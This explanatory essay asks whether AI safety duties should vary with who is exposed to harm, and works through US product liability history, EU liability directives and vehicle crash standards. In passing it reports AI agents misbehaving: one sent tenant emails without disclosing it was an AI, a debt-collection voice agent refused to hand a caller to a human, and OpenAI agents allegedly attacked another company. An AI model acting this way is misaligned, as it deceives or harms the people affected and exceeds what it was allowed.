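# Should AI safety rules depend on who bears the risk?

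## Who can be harmed by an AI system, and three ways to sort the rules

AI safety rules are legal duties for the organisations that build and run artificial intelligence, such as testing a model before release, keeping records, warning people and paying for damage. Not every system needs every duty, so lawmakers sort systems into classes with lighter or heavier duties. Most AI laws so far sort them by how capable a model is or by what people use it for. Lawmakers could also sort them by who might be harmed. An AI system can harm the business that runs it, the person who uses it, or somebody who has nothing to do with it. Regulators of cars, rockets and radiation have long set different rules for people who take part in an activity and people who don't.

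The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Like the other usual catalogues of AI risk, it is not organized by who is harmed. A malfunction falls under the same heading whether it hurts the user or a passer-by, so a debate about victims needs its own vocabulary.

### The people around a system

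The *developer* is the organisation that trains an AI model. The *operator* is the business or person that puts an AI system into use and runs it, called the "deployer" in many laws. The *user* gives the system instructions or talks with it. One person can be both operator and user, such as a freelancer who sets up an AI assistant to answer her own email. A *bystander*, often called a "third party" by lawyers, is anyone harmed by a system they don't develop, operate or use. Some bystanders are *affected persons*, people whom the system helps make decisions about, such as job applicants.

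Some of these words are used differently in the legal texts. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "operator" covers a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, as the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the umbrella term lets lawmakers write common provisions once and still give each role its own obligations. "Deployer" excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so a private user is not an operator under the Act. The Commission's original proposal, which Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* reproduces, had "the user" where the final Act has "deployer". The European Parliament's draft, also on Digital Policy Alert's site, defined "affected person", but the final Article 3 mentions affected persons without defining them.

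The boundaries between the groups are also sometimes unclear. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, counts job and visa applicants as users when they consciously interact with a system, but puts patients, students and employees among the "subjects" whom a system targets and who have little or no control over it. Some people also talk with an AI system without knowing it. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, reports the case of Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina who owed $4,000 in rent. Her landlord's leasing office gave her an extension by email, but she then received an eviction notice. An AI agent had written the emails, which didn't disclose this. Mack exchanged messages with the system, so she was a user under the definition above, but she had no more say in the matter than a bystander.

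### One wrong payment demand

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little supervision. Suppose a letting agency uses one to collect overdue rent, and a landlord tells the AI agent to collect $900 from a tenant. The agent confuses the tenant with a woman who has the same surname but has never rented from the landlord, and sends her the demand with a threat of court action.

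The agency, as operator, has to apologise, may have to compensate her, and may lose the landlord's business. Courts, regulators and insurers are already making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The landlord, as user, is still short of $900, and the real tenant has heard nothing. The landlord's remedy is uncertain. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections for people whose agents make such mistakes as murky. A user's loss is often small. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why*, describes an investor whose shopping agent had 72 eggs delivered that were not on his list.

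The woman who gets the demand may pay out of fright, or lose a day proving that she owes nothing. Futurism reports a similar case in which a debt collector's AI voice agent called a Seattle man named Ben about a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled, and would not put him through to a human. An AI agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so every loss falls on some person or organisation.

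Economists call the woman's loss an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. The agency and the landlord have a contract, so if errors cost them money, they can renegotiate the fee, demand a better agent or go back to writing letters by hand. Her lost day isn't recorded as a cost in anyone's accounts unless someone makes the agency or the developer pay for it.

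There is some evidence that companies' filings often omit the risks their AI systems pose to others. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would find important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The share was 41% for incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78% for those that harmed society at large. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

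This fits the idea of an externality, with two reservations. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so an undisclosed harm may still have been expensive for the company. Their "individuals" also include both users and bystanders, so their numbers separate harm to identifiable people from harm spread across the public, which is slightly different from separating users from strangers.

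### Capability, application, exposure

A *capability tier* is a class of duties that depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in such as the amount of computing used to train it. The rationale is that a model with dangerous abilities is dangerous wherever it ends up. For example, a rule might require any developer whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon to add safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did roughly this voluntarily in 2025, when their tests could not rule out such help.

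An *application tier* depends on the purpose a system serves. Under such a rule, anyone who sells software for ranking job applicants might have to test it for bias, whether it runs on one of the most advanced AI models or a simple scoring formula. How the rule applies therefore depends largely on who defines the purpose. Under the EU AI Act, the "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is harder to apply when a manager pastes a stack of CVs into an ordinary chatbot, because the provider may not have intended it for hiring.

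An *exposure tier* depends on whom the system can harm and on what terms. In a fenced warehouse, a robot that carries parcels can hit only a few trained workers who know how it behaves, but on a city pavement it could hit anyone. The robot's model and purpose are the same in both places, but an exposure rule would require the company to meet a stricter standard before letting it out of the warehouse.

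Real laws mix these approaches. The EU AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but its definition also mentions their reach and their effects on "society as a whole". Hiring is an obvious candidate for an application tier largely because it is the applicants who suffer from a bad ranking. So lawmakers already consider exposure when they draw up the other tiers, but it is still an open question whether exposure should trigger duties on its own.

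### The exposure pattern

Writing an exposure rule requires a more detailed description of the exposure than "bystanders at risk." A system's *exposure pattern* has six parts: which groups it can harm, how many people are in each, and whether those people know about the risk, have agreed to it, can avoid it, and share in the benefit. The pattern for the letting agency's payment agent is roughly as follows.

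| | Letting agency (operator) | Landlord (user) | Wrong recipient (bystander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | One firm | Every client who relies on the agent | Anyone the agent can mistake for a debtor |
| Knows of the risk | Yes | In outline | No, until the demand arrives |
| Has agreed | Yes | Yes, by signing up | No |
| Can avoid it | Can check demands or switch the agent off | Can do the chasing himself | Hardly |
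| Shares the benefit | Saves wages | Gets his rent sooner | No |

A person can know they are dealing with an AI system without having agreed to it. Ben could hear that he was talking to a machine, but he had never agreed to deal with one. Mack did not know. The ability to avoid harm also varies by degree. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reflects this in the categories it uses to sort 962 AI incidents. Its "participants" encounter an AI system while doing something else, like applying for a job or shopping. Its "public" is harmed during ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, which nobody can opt out of. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer has bought the same software.

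In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system and who rarely gain from it. The most common cause was malicious use, such as fake videos of real people. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, in which the person interacting with the system was usually the one harmed. They attribute the difference to generative AI. But both counts rest on publicly reported incidents, and a faked video is more newsworthy than bad advice from a chatbot, so neither can establish how often bystanders are harmed more than users.

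Most of these six parts follow from a model of risk by the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson, who distinguish three parties to almost any decision about risk: those exposed to it, those who decide on it and those who benefit from it. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list the seven questions that Hermansson and Hansson ask about these parties. Do the exposed people benefit from the risk? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? If not, could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? How far do the exposed people decide on the risk themselves? Do they have the relevant information? Are there some who can't be informed or included? Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

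One person can hold several of these roles at once. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes working out who holds which roles and then looking for ethically problematic combinations. In the rent case, the agency decides, benefits and carries some of the risk, which gives it a reason of its own to be careful. The woman with the wrong surname is exposed to the risk but neither decides nor benefits. Worse, the agency gains a little from her exposure, since each check it skips saves wages. The landlord's role is less clear. He chose to use the agent and gains from it, but he cannot inspect the model or tell how often it confuses people, so he may barely count as a decision-maker.

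This does not mean that exposing a stranger to risk is always wrong. Everyone who drives down a street does it to the residents. Hansson, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, argues that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. Drivers and residents are mostly the same people, and they all get to use roads. It is less clear that people who live near test routes for driverless cars are part of such a system. *Dominating Risk Impositions* objects that companies and state officials decide where the tests take place, and that the law does not require them to consult the people who might get hit.

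The model is limited as a guide to lawmaking because it identifies the facts that matter but provides no way to weigh them. Hermansson and Hansson accept that what counts as fair depends on the moral theory one applies. Two people could therefore agree on every cell of the table above and still disagree about how much testing the agency owes to the woman with the wrong surname.

### Suing afterwards and duties beforehand

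People who argue about protecting bystanders often treat two questions as one. The first is who may sue after harm occurs, and on what grounds. Under *negligence*, the woman would have to show that the agency or the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, she would have to show that the agent caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. The second question is what a developer or operator must do before any harm occurs, such as testing how often the agent confuses names or having a person read each first demand.

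*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists this choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors in the design of AI rules. Lawmakers could let every injured stranger sue but require nothing before release, or they could require extensive tests to protect strangers but give them no right to sue. California has sued OpenAI over AI agents that allegedly attacked another company, Hugging Face (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill*, 2026). That lawsuit concerns responsibility after the fact, so whatever the court decides, lawmakers will still have to settle what tests developers must run in advance to protect outside companies.

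The two are connected because a developer who expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. The strength of that reason depends on whether victims sue. Few people would hire a lawyer over $266, and someone who loses money to a faked voice may never find out which system produced it. Allmendinger and colleagues observe that harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim. Duties that apply before harm occurs matter most in these situations.

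It also helps to distinguish the party that bears a duty from the party the duty protects. Curl and Rozenshtein go through seven kinds of actor that lawmakers can target, from chip makers to end users. Bystanders are not on the list, and could hardly be, since they do nothing that a rule could require them to change. An exposure rule would still bind developers and operators, changing only what triggers their duties.

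### The main positions

Those who want stricter duties toward bystanders argue that people who neither chose a system nor gain from it have the strongest claim to protection in advance. Others hold that users deserve at least as much protection, because a user who clicks "accept" has seldom understood the risk and often has no real alternative. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, users and affected members of the public together ranked as the most vulnerable, so the experts did not clearly favour either group. Defenders of capability tiers reply that the gravest harms come from what a model can do, regardless of who is exposed. Defenders of application tiers prefer to start from the system's purpose, since it shows what is at stake in a decision about a job or a medical treatment. Some would keep the existing tiers and use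 exposure only to adjust the duties within them.

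## Product liability: from buyers to anyone injured

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone. At first it protected only the buyer. Over more than a century, American courts extended it to people who used the product and then to people who had neither bought nor used it. Families are already suing chatbot makers under this law. Courts heard many of the arguments about insiders and outsiders long before anyone made them about AI, but some questions are still open. In April 2026, Justice Shirley Watts (2026), writing for Maryland's highest court in *Quinn v. General Electric*, had to work through this history to decide the case of a woman who fell ill after washing her husband's work clothes.

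### The contract requirement

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the party who had sold it to them. Lawyers call the link between the two sides of a contract *privity*. In the classic case, Winterbottom v. Wright (England, 1842), a man was hurt when the mail coach he was using broke down, and he lost his claim against the firm that had agreed to provide it. Cochran (1993) points out in *Dangerous Products and Injured Bystanders* that the rule also shut out bystanders.

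New York's courts gradually made exceptions, for a mislabelled poison, a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo turned the exceptions into a rule. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and it threw him out when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without inspecting it, and argued that it owed a duty of care only to its own customer, the dealer. Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a manufacturer must take care "irrespective of contract" if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

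MacPherson owned the car and was sitting in it, so the judgment did not settle what Buick would have owed a pedestrian. Later courts extended negligence claims to bystanders, but a bystander still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which is hard to do without knowing how the product was made.

### Strict liability reaches the bystander

Buyers had an easier route because a sale normally carries an implied *warranty*, a promise that the goods are fit for use, which a buyer can enforce without showing that anyone was careless. Courts extended this promise to the buyer's family and other users. In 1963 California's Supreme Court dropped the contract requirement and made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of American law carry great weight with judges, published a general version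 of this rule in 1965 as section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for the physical harm the product causes that person, even if the business took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

The Institute left bystanders out, and was unusually frank about why in an official note, comment o, which Watts quotes. Courts had so far rejected claims from passers-by hit by exploding bottles and pedestrians hit by cars. The Institute saw no essential reason for this, except that such people have less ground than a paying customer to expect protection. But the pressure for the new rule had come from consumers, and nobody was pushing as hard on behalf of "casual strangers", since people who might one day be hit by somebody else's car don't organise.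 The Institute therefore neither approved nor disapproved of including them.

Four years later, in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California court extended liability to injured bystanders in an opinion by Justice Raymond Peters. Sandra Elmore's station wagon was six weeks old and had done 2,751 miles when a driver behind her saw sparks under it. The station wagon then swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose and that nothing Elmore did could have caused that. Both women sued, and the trial judge dismissed both cases before the jury could decide them.

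Peters reinstated them. He reasoned that strict liability comes from the law, not from an agreement, so it cannot depend on whether the victim had a contract or a promise of safety. A carmaker can also easily foresee that a defective car will hit somebody outside it. He added that if the law distinguished between bystanders and users at all, it should protect bystanders more, because a buyer can inspect a product and choose reputable makers and shops, while a bystander ordinarily can do neither.

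The court held that the reasons for protecting buyers apply equally to bystanders, and gave Waters the same claim against the manufacturer and the retailer that Elmore had. The argument for giving bystanders greater protection was an aside and was not necessary to the result.

It also rests on an overestimate of what buyers can do. Elmore had noticed the car shimmying at 60 miles an hour, but her husband could barely feel anything when he drove it, and neither could have known about the drive shaft. New York's highest court was more realistic when it reached the same result in *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), in an opinion by Judge Hugh Jones. Christino Paglia's four-month-old Chrysler had drifted over a double line and hit the Codlings' car head-on. Jones asked how many car owners have any idea how power steering works. He wrote that buyers can rarely detect a defect in a modern product, and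 that bystanders are even worse off because they have no chance to choose the manufacturer. On this account, users and bystanders differ in degree, mostly in whether they could choose the manufacturer.

Jones also argued on economic grounds that if Chrysler has to pay the Codlings, it will pass some of the cost on to its customers, who benefit from the cars, and will have a reason to build safer ones. The judgment makes the stranger's loss, which would otherwise be an externality, part of the price of the car. The jury had found that Chrysler was not negligent, so under the older law the Codlings would have got nothing from the company. Instead, they kept net awards of $100,000 and $150,000. The court overturned Paglia's own award because the jury had never considered whether he had driven carefully.

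Jones listed eight states that had already allowed such claims, and most others followed. The Institute's Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes sellers liable for harm to "persons", without mentioning users. Indiana reached a similar result with a statute that counts as a "consumer" any bystander who could reasonably be expected near the product. But Alabama's version of strict liability still requires the product to be unreasonably dangerous to the plaintiff "as the ultimate user or consumer", which on its face means a bystander must prove negligence.

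### Tests written for the buyer

The right to sue helps an injured person little if the product does not count as defective. Many product cases depend on an alleged *design defect*, a flaw in the design of a whole product line rather than a fault in one item. Courts had built several of the tests for design defects around a buyer who knows roughly what the product is, and most of the tests stayed the same when bystanders won the right to sue over these defects.

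Under the *consumer expectations test*, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than the ordinary buyer would expect. The Institute's example is whiskey, which is not defective just because it makes people drunk. Cochran points out that the example mentions only the risk to the drinker, although alcohol is also an obvious danger to other people on the road. A buyer who knows the danger can decide that the product is worth it, but the other people on the road don't make that choice, and they get neither the whiskey nor any saving from a cheaper design.

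Wisconsin's Supreme Court addressed the problem in *Horst v. Deere & Co.* (2009). Michael Horst was mowing his lawn in reverse on a John Deere riding mower when he ran over his two-year-old son Jonathan and severed both of the boy's feet. The mower normally cut out in reverse, but Deere had fitted a switch that overrode this. The family argued that the jury should ask what an ordinary bystander would expect of a mower, since the switch endangered people behind the machine far more than the person riding it. Justice Michael Gableman rejected this test. He wrote that bystanders may have no expectations about a product they have never heard of, and that it is impossible to say who the ordinary bystander is. If a combine harvester injures somebody, for example, the "ordinary bystander" could be a neighbouring farmer or a city dweller who doesn't know what a combine does.

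That is a good objection to asking what bystanders expect, but it gives no reason to ask only what buyers expect. Gableman partly answered this by noting that buyers also expect products to be safe for the people around them, and that juries may take this into account. Stafford Law's *WI Supreme Court Risk Utility Test Does Not Replace Consumer Contemplation Test* reports that Wisconsin has since kept the buyer's viewpoint. Other states ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. These tests suit bystanders better, because a jury can count harm to anyone without guessing what the victim expected. By 1972, California had also stopped requiring proof that a product was unreasonably dangerous "to the user or consumer", in an opinion by Justice Raymond Sullivan.

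The *obvious-danger rule* has a similar flaw. Some courts excuse a manufacturer when the danger is plain to see, because a buyer who can see it can avoid it. Robert Pike was directing trucks at night on a Californian dam site when an earth-moving machine backed over him. He was wearing a luminous jacket and standing 30 to 40 feet behind it. The engine box blocked the driver's view of an area 48 feet long and 20 feet wide, and an engineer testified that two mirrors would have reduced the blind area to a cone 12 feet long. The manufacturer argued that the danger was obvious. Justice Stanley Mosk (1970), in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.*, answered that a man standing behind a machine does not necessarily know that its driver can't see him, and that the buyer's knowledge of the blind spot did not make Pike safer.

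Warnings have the same weakness. Under section 402A, a product that is safe if people follow an adequate warning is not defective. But the warning goes to the person who has the manual. Deere's manual told owners to stop the blades before backing up and to look out for children. Michael Horst had read this and ignored it, and Jonathan, at two, was too young to read it.

*Assumption of risk* bars a claim by a user who discovers a defect and unreasonably keeps using the product. It rarely fits a bystander, who has not discovered the defect, but a court could mistakenly treat the user's acceptance of the risk as everyone's. Jones guarded against this in Codling. A victim who was using the product loses if reasonable care would have revealed both the defect and its danger, but this rule does not apply to bystanders.

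All four rules would work against the woman who got the wrong payment demand in the letting agency example. Suppose the developer warns that its agent sometimes confuses people with the same surname, and the agency buys it anyway because it is cheap. The ordinary buyer now expects the error, the danger is obvious to anyone who reads the warning, and the agency has accepted the risk, but the woman's position has not changed.

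### Quinn v. General Electric

Jo Ann Allen's husband, Willard Phillips, insulated two General Electric turbines at a Maryland power plant in 1963 and 1964 with material that contained asbestos. The site had nowhere for the insulators to wash or change, so he came home every day in dusty clothes. Every other day she shook them out and laundered them. She never visited the plant. Decades later she developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and died of it. Robin Quinn carried on the lawsuit for her estate.

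The case was in the District of Columbia's courts but turned on Maryland law. To win on a design defect in Maryland, a plaintiff must prove four things: the product was defective when it left the seller, it was unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer, the defect caused the injury, and the product reached the consumer without substantial change, as the seller expected. The District's Court of Appeals asked Maryland's Supreme Court whether a bystander must also prove that the seller owed her a duty. That requirement would bring back much of the negligence inquiry that strict liability was meant to spare victims. The Maryland judges narrowed the question to household members who, like Allen, had been exposed to asbestos through a worker's clothing.

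General Electric argued that strict liability protects users, consumers and bystanders, but that a bystander is someone "present when and where the products at issue were used". Allen had been miles away. Watts rejected this definition because asbestos fibres travel, people breathe them in elsewhere, and the illness appears years later. The court held that someone in Allen's position need not prove a duty. She must prove that she came into contact with the product and that the seller could have foreseen this contact, but not that the seller could have foreseen her injury.

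Quinn's expert said scientists knew before 1965 that taking hazardous dust home was dangerous. General Electric replied that his sources had little to do with asbestos and were about protecting workers, not their families. In a state that requires the injury to be foreseeable, that dispute can end the case. A federal court applying Kentucky law rejected a similar claim in 2009 because it found the injury unforeseeable.

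The ruling does not extend to warnings. In Maryland, a plaintiff who claims that a manufacturer failed to warn must still prove a duty, and bystanders have struggled to do so. In 2013 the court ruled against a woman who had breathed asbestos from her grandfather's clothes, because the manufacturer could not have foreseen her injury and had no practical way at the time to prevent it with a warning. In 2008 it ruled against a widow whose husband had died in a collision with a driver suffering a bad reaction to insulin medication. It held that the drug company owed the husband no duty to warn the driver. Many complaints about AI systems are similar to the widow's, in that they fault a developer for not warning its users about a risk to other people.

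The court declined to define "bystander" or to say whether the rule applies outside asbestos cases. The decision still had an immediate effect. Mealey's *Appellate Court Vacates Asbestos Duty Ruling After Maryland High Court Decision* (2026) reports that the District's Court of Appeals sent a take-home asbestos case back to the trial court the following month.

The argument over General Electric's definition may matter more for AI than the asbestos does, because software regularly harms people who are nowhere near it. A woman whose faked voice appears in a fraudulent call was not present when someone used the voice generator, so General Electric's definition would exclude her. Under the Maryland rule, the dispute would be over whether she had "contact" with the product, a test that is hard to apply to a voice generator. Section 402A would be another obstacle, since it covers physical harm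 and most victims of fraud lose only money.

### The European directive and what it leaves out

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a bill in Congress would declare that AI systems are. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026, and products put on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive.

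Any natural person who suffers covered damage from a defective product may claim, but companies may not. Bystanders therefore need no special doctrine. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the first standard refers to what the public at large may expect, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must still consider the needs of the product's intended users, and the listed factors don't include a similar one for bystanders, but nothing limits the test to the buyer's point of view.

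A court must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control or from its failure to supply safety updates. To help victims prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

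The directive treats bystanders and users equally, but it limits the kinds of damage they can claim for. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Many people whom AI systems harm without physical contact therefore have no claim under it, including the woman who paid a stranger's rent out of fright and a job applicant whom a biased system rejected.

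In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of them bring negligence claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused what the system did. It would have covered any damage that national law recognises, and applied to operators as well as developers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

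The withdrawal matters most for claims against operators. The Product Liability Directive mainly covers those who make and supply products, so it does not apply to a letting agency that merely uses somebody else's AI agent. The woman must sue the agency under her own country's law and prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. The withdrawn proposal would have made it easier for her to find out what had happened inside the system, if the system counted as high-risk, and to connect it to the demand she received. She would still have had to show that the agency was at fault.

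### Level with users, seldom above them

Courts gave bystanders the same claim that users already had, and they have made little use of the passage in Elmore that supporters of stricter duties toward bystanders are most likely to quote. Kentucky's highest court found "no substantial reason for protecting one class of persons and not the other", which is an argument against favouring either group. Some differences remain. Bystanders escape some defences that defeat users' claims, as in Codling and Pike, but several states make them prove that their injury was foreseeable, and a duty to warn may not extend to them. A bystander's family can still win a great deal of money under the ordinary rules, as one did in 2025 over a death involving Tesla's Autopilot.

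Cochran proposed going further by making manufacturers of dangerous products pay injured bystanders even if the product has no defect, as the law already does with abnormally dangerous activities. He limited this to products that most people don't use, such as guns and snowmobiles, because their owners impose a risk on others who don't impose the same risk on them. He acknowledged that courts generally still required a defect. Wisconsin's court later rejected even the milder idea of judging a product by what bystanders expect. Gableman objected that this would create "different levels of duty", so that the same mower could be defective if it hurt a child but acceptable if it hurt the driver in the same way, and that manufacturers couldn't plan for that.

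That objection has less force against an exposure tier. Gableman was considering a standard that changes after the accident, depending on who got hurt. A regulator who sets a stricter testing duty for robots on public pavements tells the manufacturer beforehand, and the duty is the same whether the robot then hits its owner or a stranger. Product liability therefore gives good support to the view that bystanders should get no less protection than users, but only a few judges' remarks support giving them more. The courts in these cases were deciding who should pay for an injury that had already happened, so their decisions do not show that duties set in advance must be equal.

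Gableman also found it "difficult to conceive" of a product that endangers bystanders but not its user. He was probably right about lawn mowers, but it is much easier to see how a program that imitates other people's voices could endanger them and not its user.

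## Car safety: occupants and people outside the car

Courts in product cases decide who pays after someone is hurt, while car regulators set most of their requirements before a car is sold. Regulators write separate requirements to protect occupants and people outside the car, so a government can be strict about one group and lax about the other. In the United States, crash rules have been much stricter about protecting occupants.

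### Two sets of crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US car safety standards. Its "200 series" of crash standards is meant to protect vehicle occupants (Mondaq, *NHTSA amends occupant protection safety standards to account for autonomous vehicles*). In the main frontal test, a car hits a rigid wall at up to 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. Engineers calculate a head injury score from how sharply and how long a dummy's head decelerates, and an adult dummy's score may not exceed 700. Other standards in the series cover side impacts, crushed roofs and hard surfaces in the cabin.

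US rules protect people outside the car mainly by making collisions less likely. They require brakes, lights and, since 2018, a camera that shows the driver what is behind the car. A rule from April 2024 requires nearly all new cars to have automatic emergency braking that also works for pedestrians by 2029. Claims Journal (2025) reports that carmakers have asked President Trump and a court to undo the rule. No US standard limits how hard a car's hood may be to reduce injuries to pedestrians in a collision.

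Many other countries have such a limit. Under UN Regulation No. 127, a laboratory fires child-sized and adult-sized dummy heads at the hood at 35 km/h (22 mph), and a dummy leg at the bumper at 40 km/h. The head injury score may not exceed 1,000 over two thirds of the test area or 1,700 over the rest. Carmakers can pass by leaving room for the hood to bend before it hits the engine. The European Union has required pedestrian crash tests for new models since 2005, and since July 2026 it has also required every new car sold there to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists.

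The pedestrian limits are looser than the American limit for occupants, but the scores are hard to compare because occupant tests use a whole dummy and pedestrian tests use only a dummy's head. Carmakers also have fewer ways to protect pedestrians, since seat belts only help people inside the car.

The United States voted for a global version of the pedestrian tests in 2008, but didn't propose its own standard until September 2024. The proposed standard (NHTSA, 2024) would require passenger vehicles to reduce the risk of serious or fatal head injuries to child and adult pedestrians, but it has no leg test. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Proposes New Vehicle Requirement to Reduce Pedestrian Deaths* (2024) gives the agency's estimate that the standard would save about 67 lives a year, which is less than 1% of the 7,522 pedestrians killed by vehicles in the United States in 2022.

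The estimate is low partly because the test covers impacts only up to 25 mph, and many fatal impacts are faster. Another reason is that most US cars built on international platforms already have the protective design, because other countries require it. NHTSA is mainly targeting "uniquely American" pickups and large SUVs, which it says made up nearly a quarter of passenger vehicle sales in 2020. Foreign rules have therefore given American pedestrians some protection, but the least when they are hit by vehicles designed for the US market.

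The proposal has not become law. In February 2026, FR Tracker, a site that follows US federal rules, listed two notices from the proposal stage, the later one from November 2024, and no final rule.

NHTSA has also been slow to include pedestrians in its star ratings, which inform buyers but don't bind carmakers. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* notes that pedestrian deaths have risen markedly in recent decades while overall crash deaths have generally fallen. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopted most of the European ratings programme's pedestrian tests, starting with 2026 models. NHTSA (2025) postponed them by one model year, after the carmakers' trade group complained that the schedule left too little time for design changes and that very few vehicles would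 qualify for the top ratings. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* reports that the agency has since proposed delaying other parts of the programme.

### A vehicle with nobody inside

Until recently, every road vehicle had at least one occupant, the driver. Companies now build small self-driving delivery vehicles that have no seats and carry no people. The older standards might still have required airbags in them.

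NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) exempts vehicles built only to carry property from the occupant-protection standards. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles* calls these "occupant-less vehicles". Driverless vehicles that carry passengers must still protect them as well as ordinary cars do, even if they have no steering wheel. Both kinds of vehicle may use the same automated driving system, so the difference in duties depends entirely on whether there is anyone inside who could be hurt. The rule is therefore a working example of an exposure tier, although it only removes duties.

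A delivery vehicle still needs working brakes and lights to protect people outside it, and NHTSA can still order a recall if the vehicle has a dangerous defect. But the United States has no crash standard for pedestrians, so without the occupant rules, very little governs what happens when the vehicle hits somebody.

Some rules that protect people outside the car also depend on the driver. The backup-camera rule exists largely because drivers were reversing over small children, but it works by showing the driver an image. In 2020, NHTSA exempted Nuro's driverless delivery vehicle from parts of that rule and from requirements for mirrors and an ordinary windscreen. A child behind a driverless vehicle needs just as much protection, so the regulator has to find another way to require it. Rear visibility is one of the standards that NHTSA now plans to update for automated vehicles, according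 to Sidley.

AI rules that rely on a "human in the loop" have the same weakness. For example, a requirement to warn users about wrong payment demands protects the people who receive them only as long as a user reads the demands before they are sent.

### What car buyers choose

Carmakers might protect people outside the car without a rule if buyers wanted them to, but evidence from sales and crashes suggests that buyers often end up with cars that are more dangerous to those people.

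In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, the economist Michelle White (2004) used a national sample of police-recorded crashes to estimate what happens when drivers switch from cars to SUVs, pickups and other light trucks. Families often bought these vehicles because they thought them safer, and in collisions with cars they were right. But for each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 more happened to other people, including car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

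SUV drivers may drive differently from small-car drivers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the vehicle. To address this, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) studied collisions in police records from eight states and estimated the effect of weight in three ways in *Pounds That Kill*. For a car of a given weight, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of a death in that car by 40–50%. They estimated the total cost of crashes that drivers impose on others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon.

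Car weight is an arms race because a heavier car protects one family but increases the danger to everyone else, who then have a reason to buy heavier cars too. The buyer's motive makes no difference, since a pickup bought to tow a boat adds the same danger as one bought to survive a crash.

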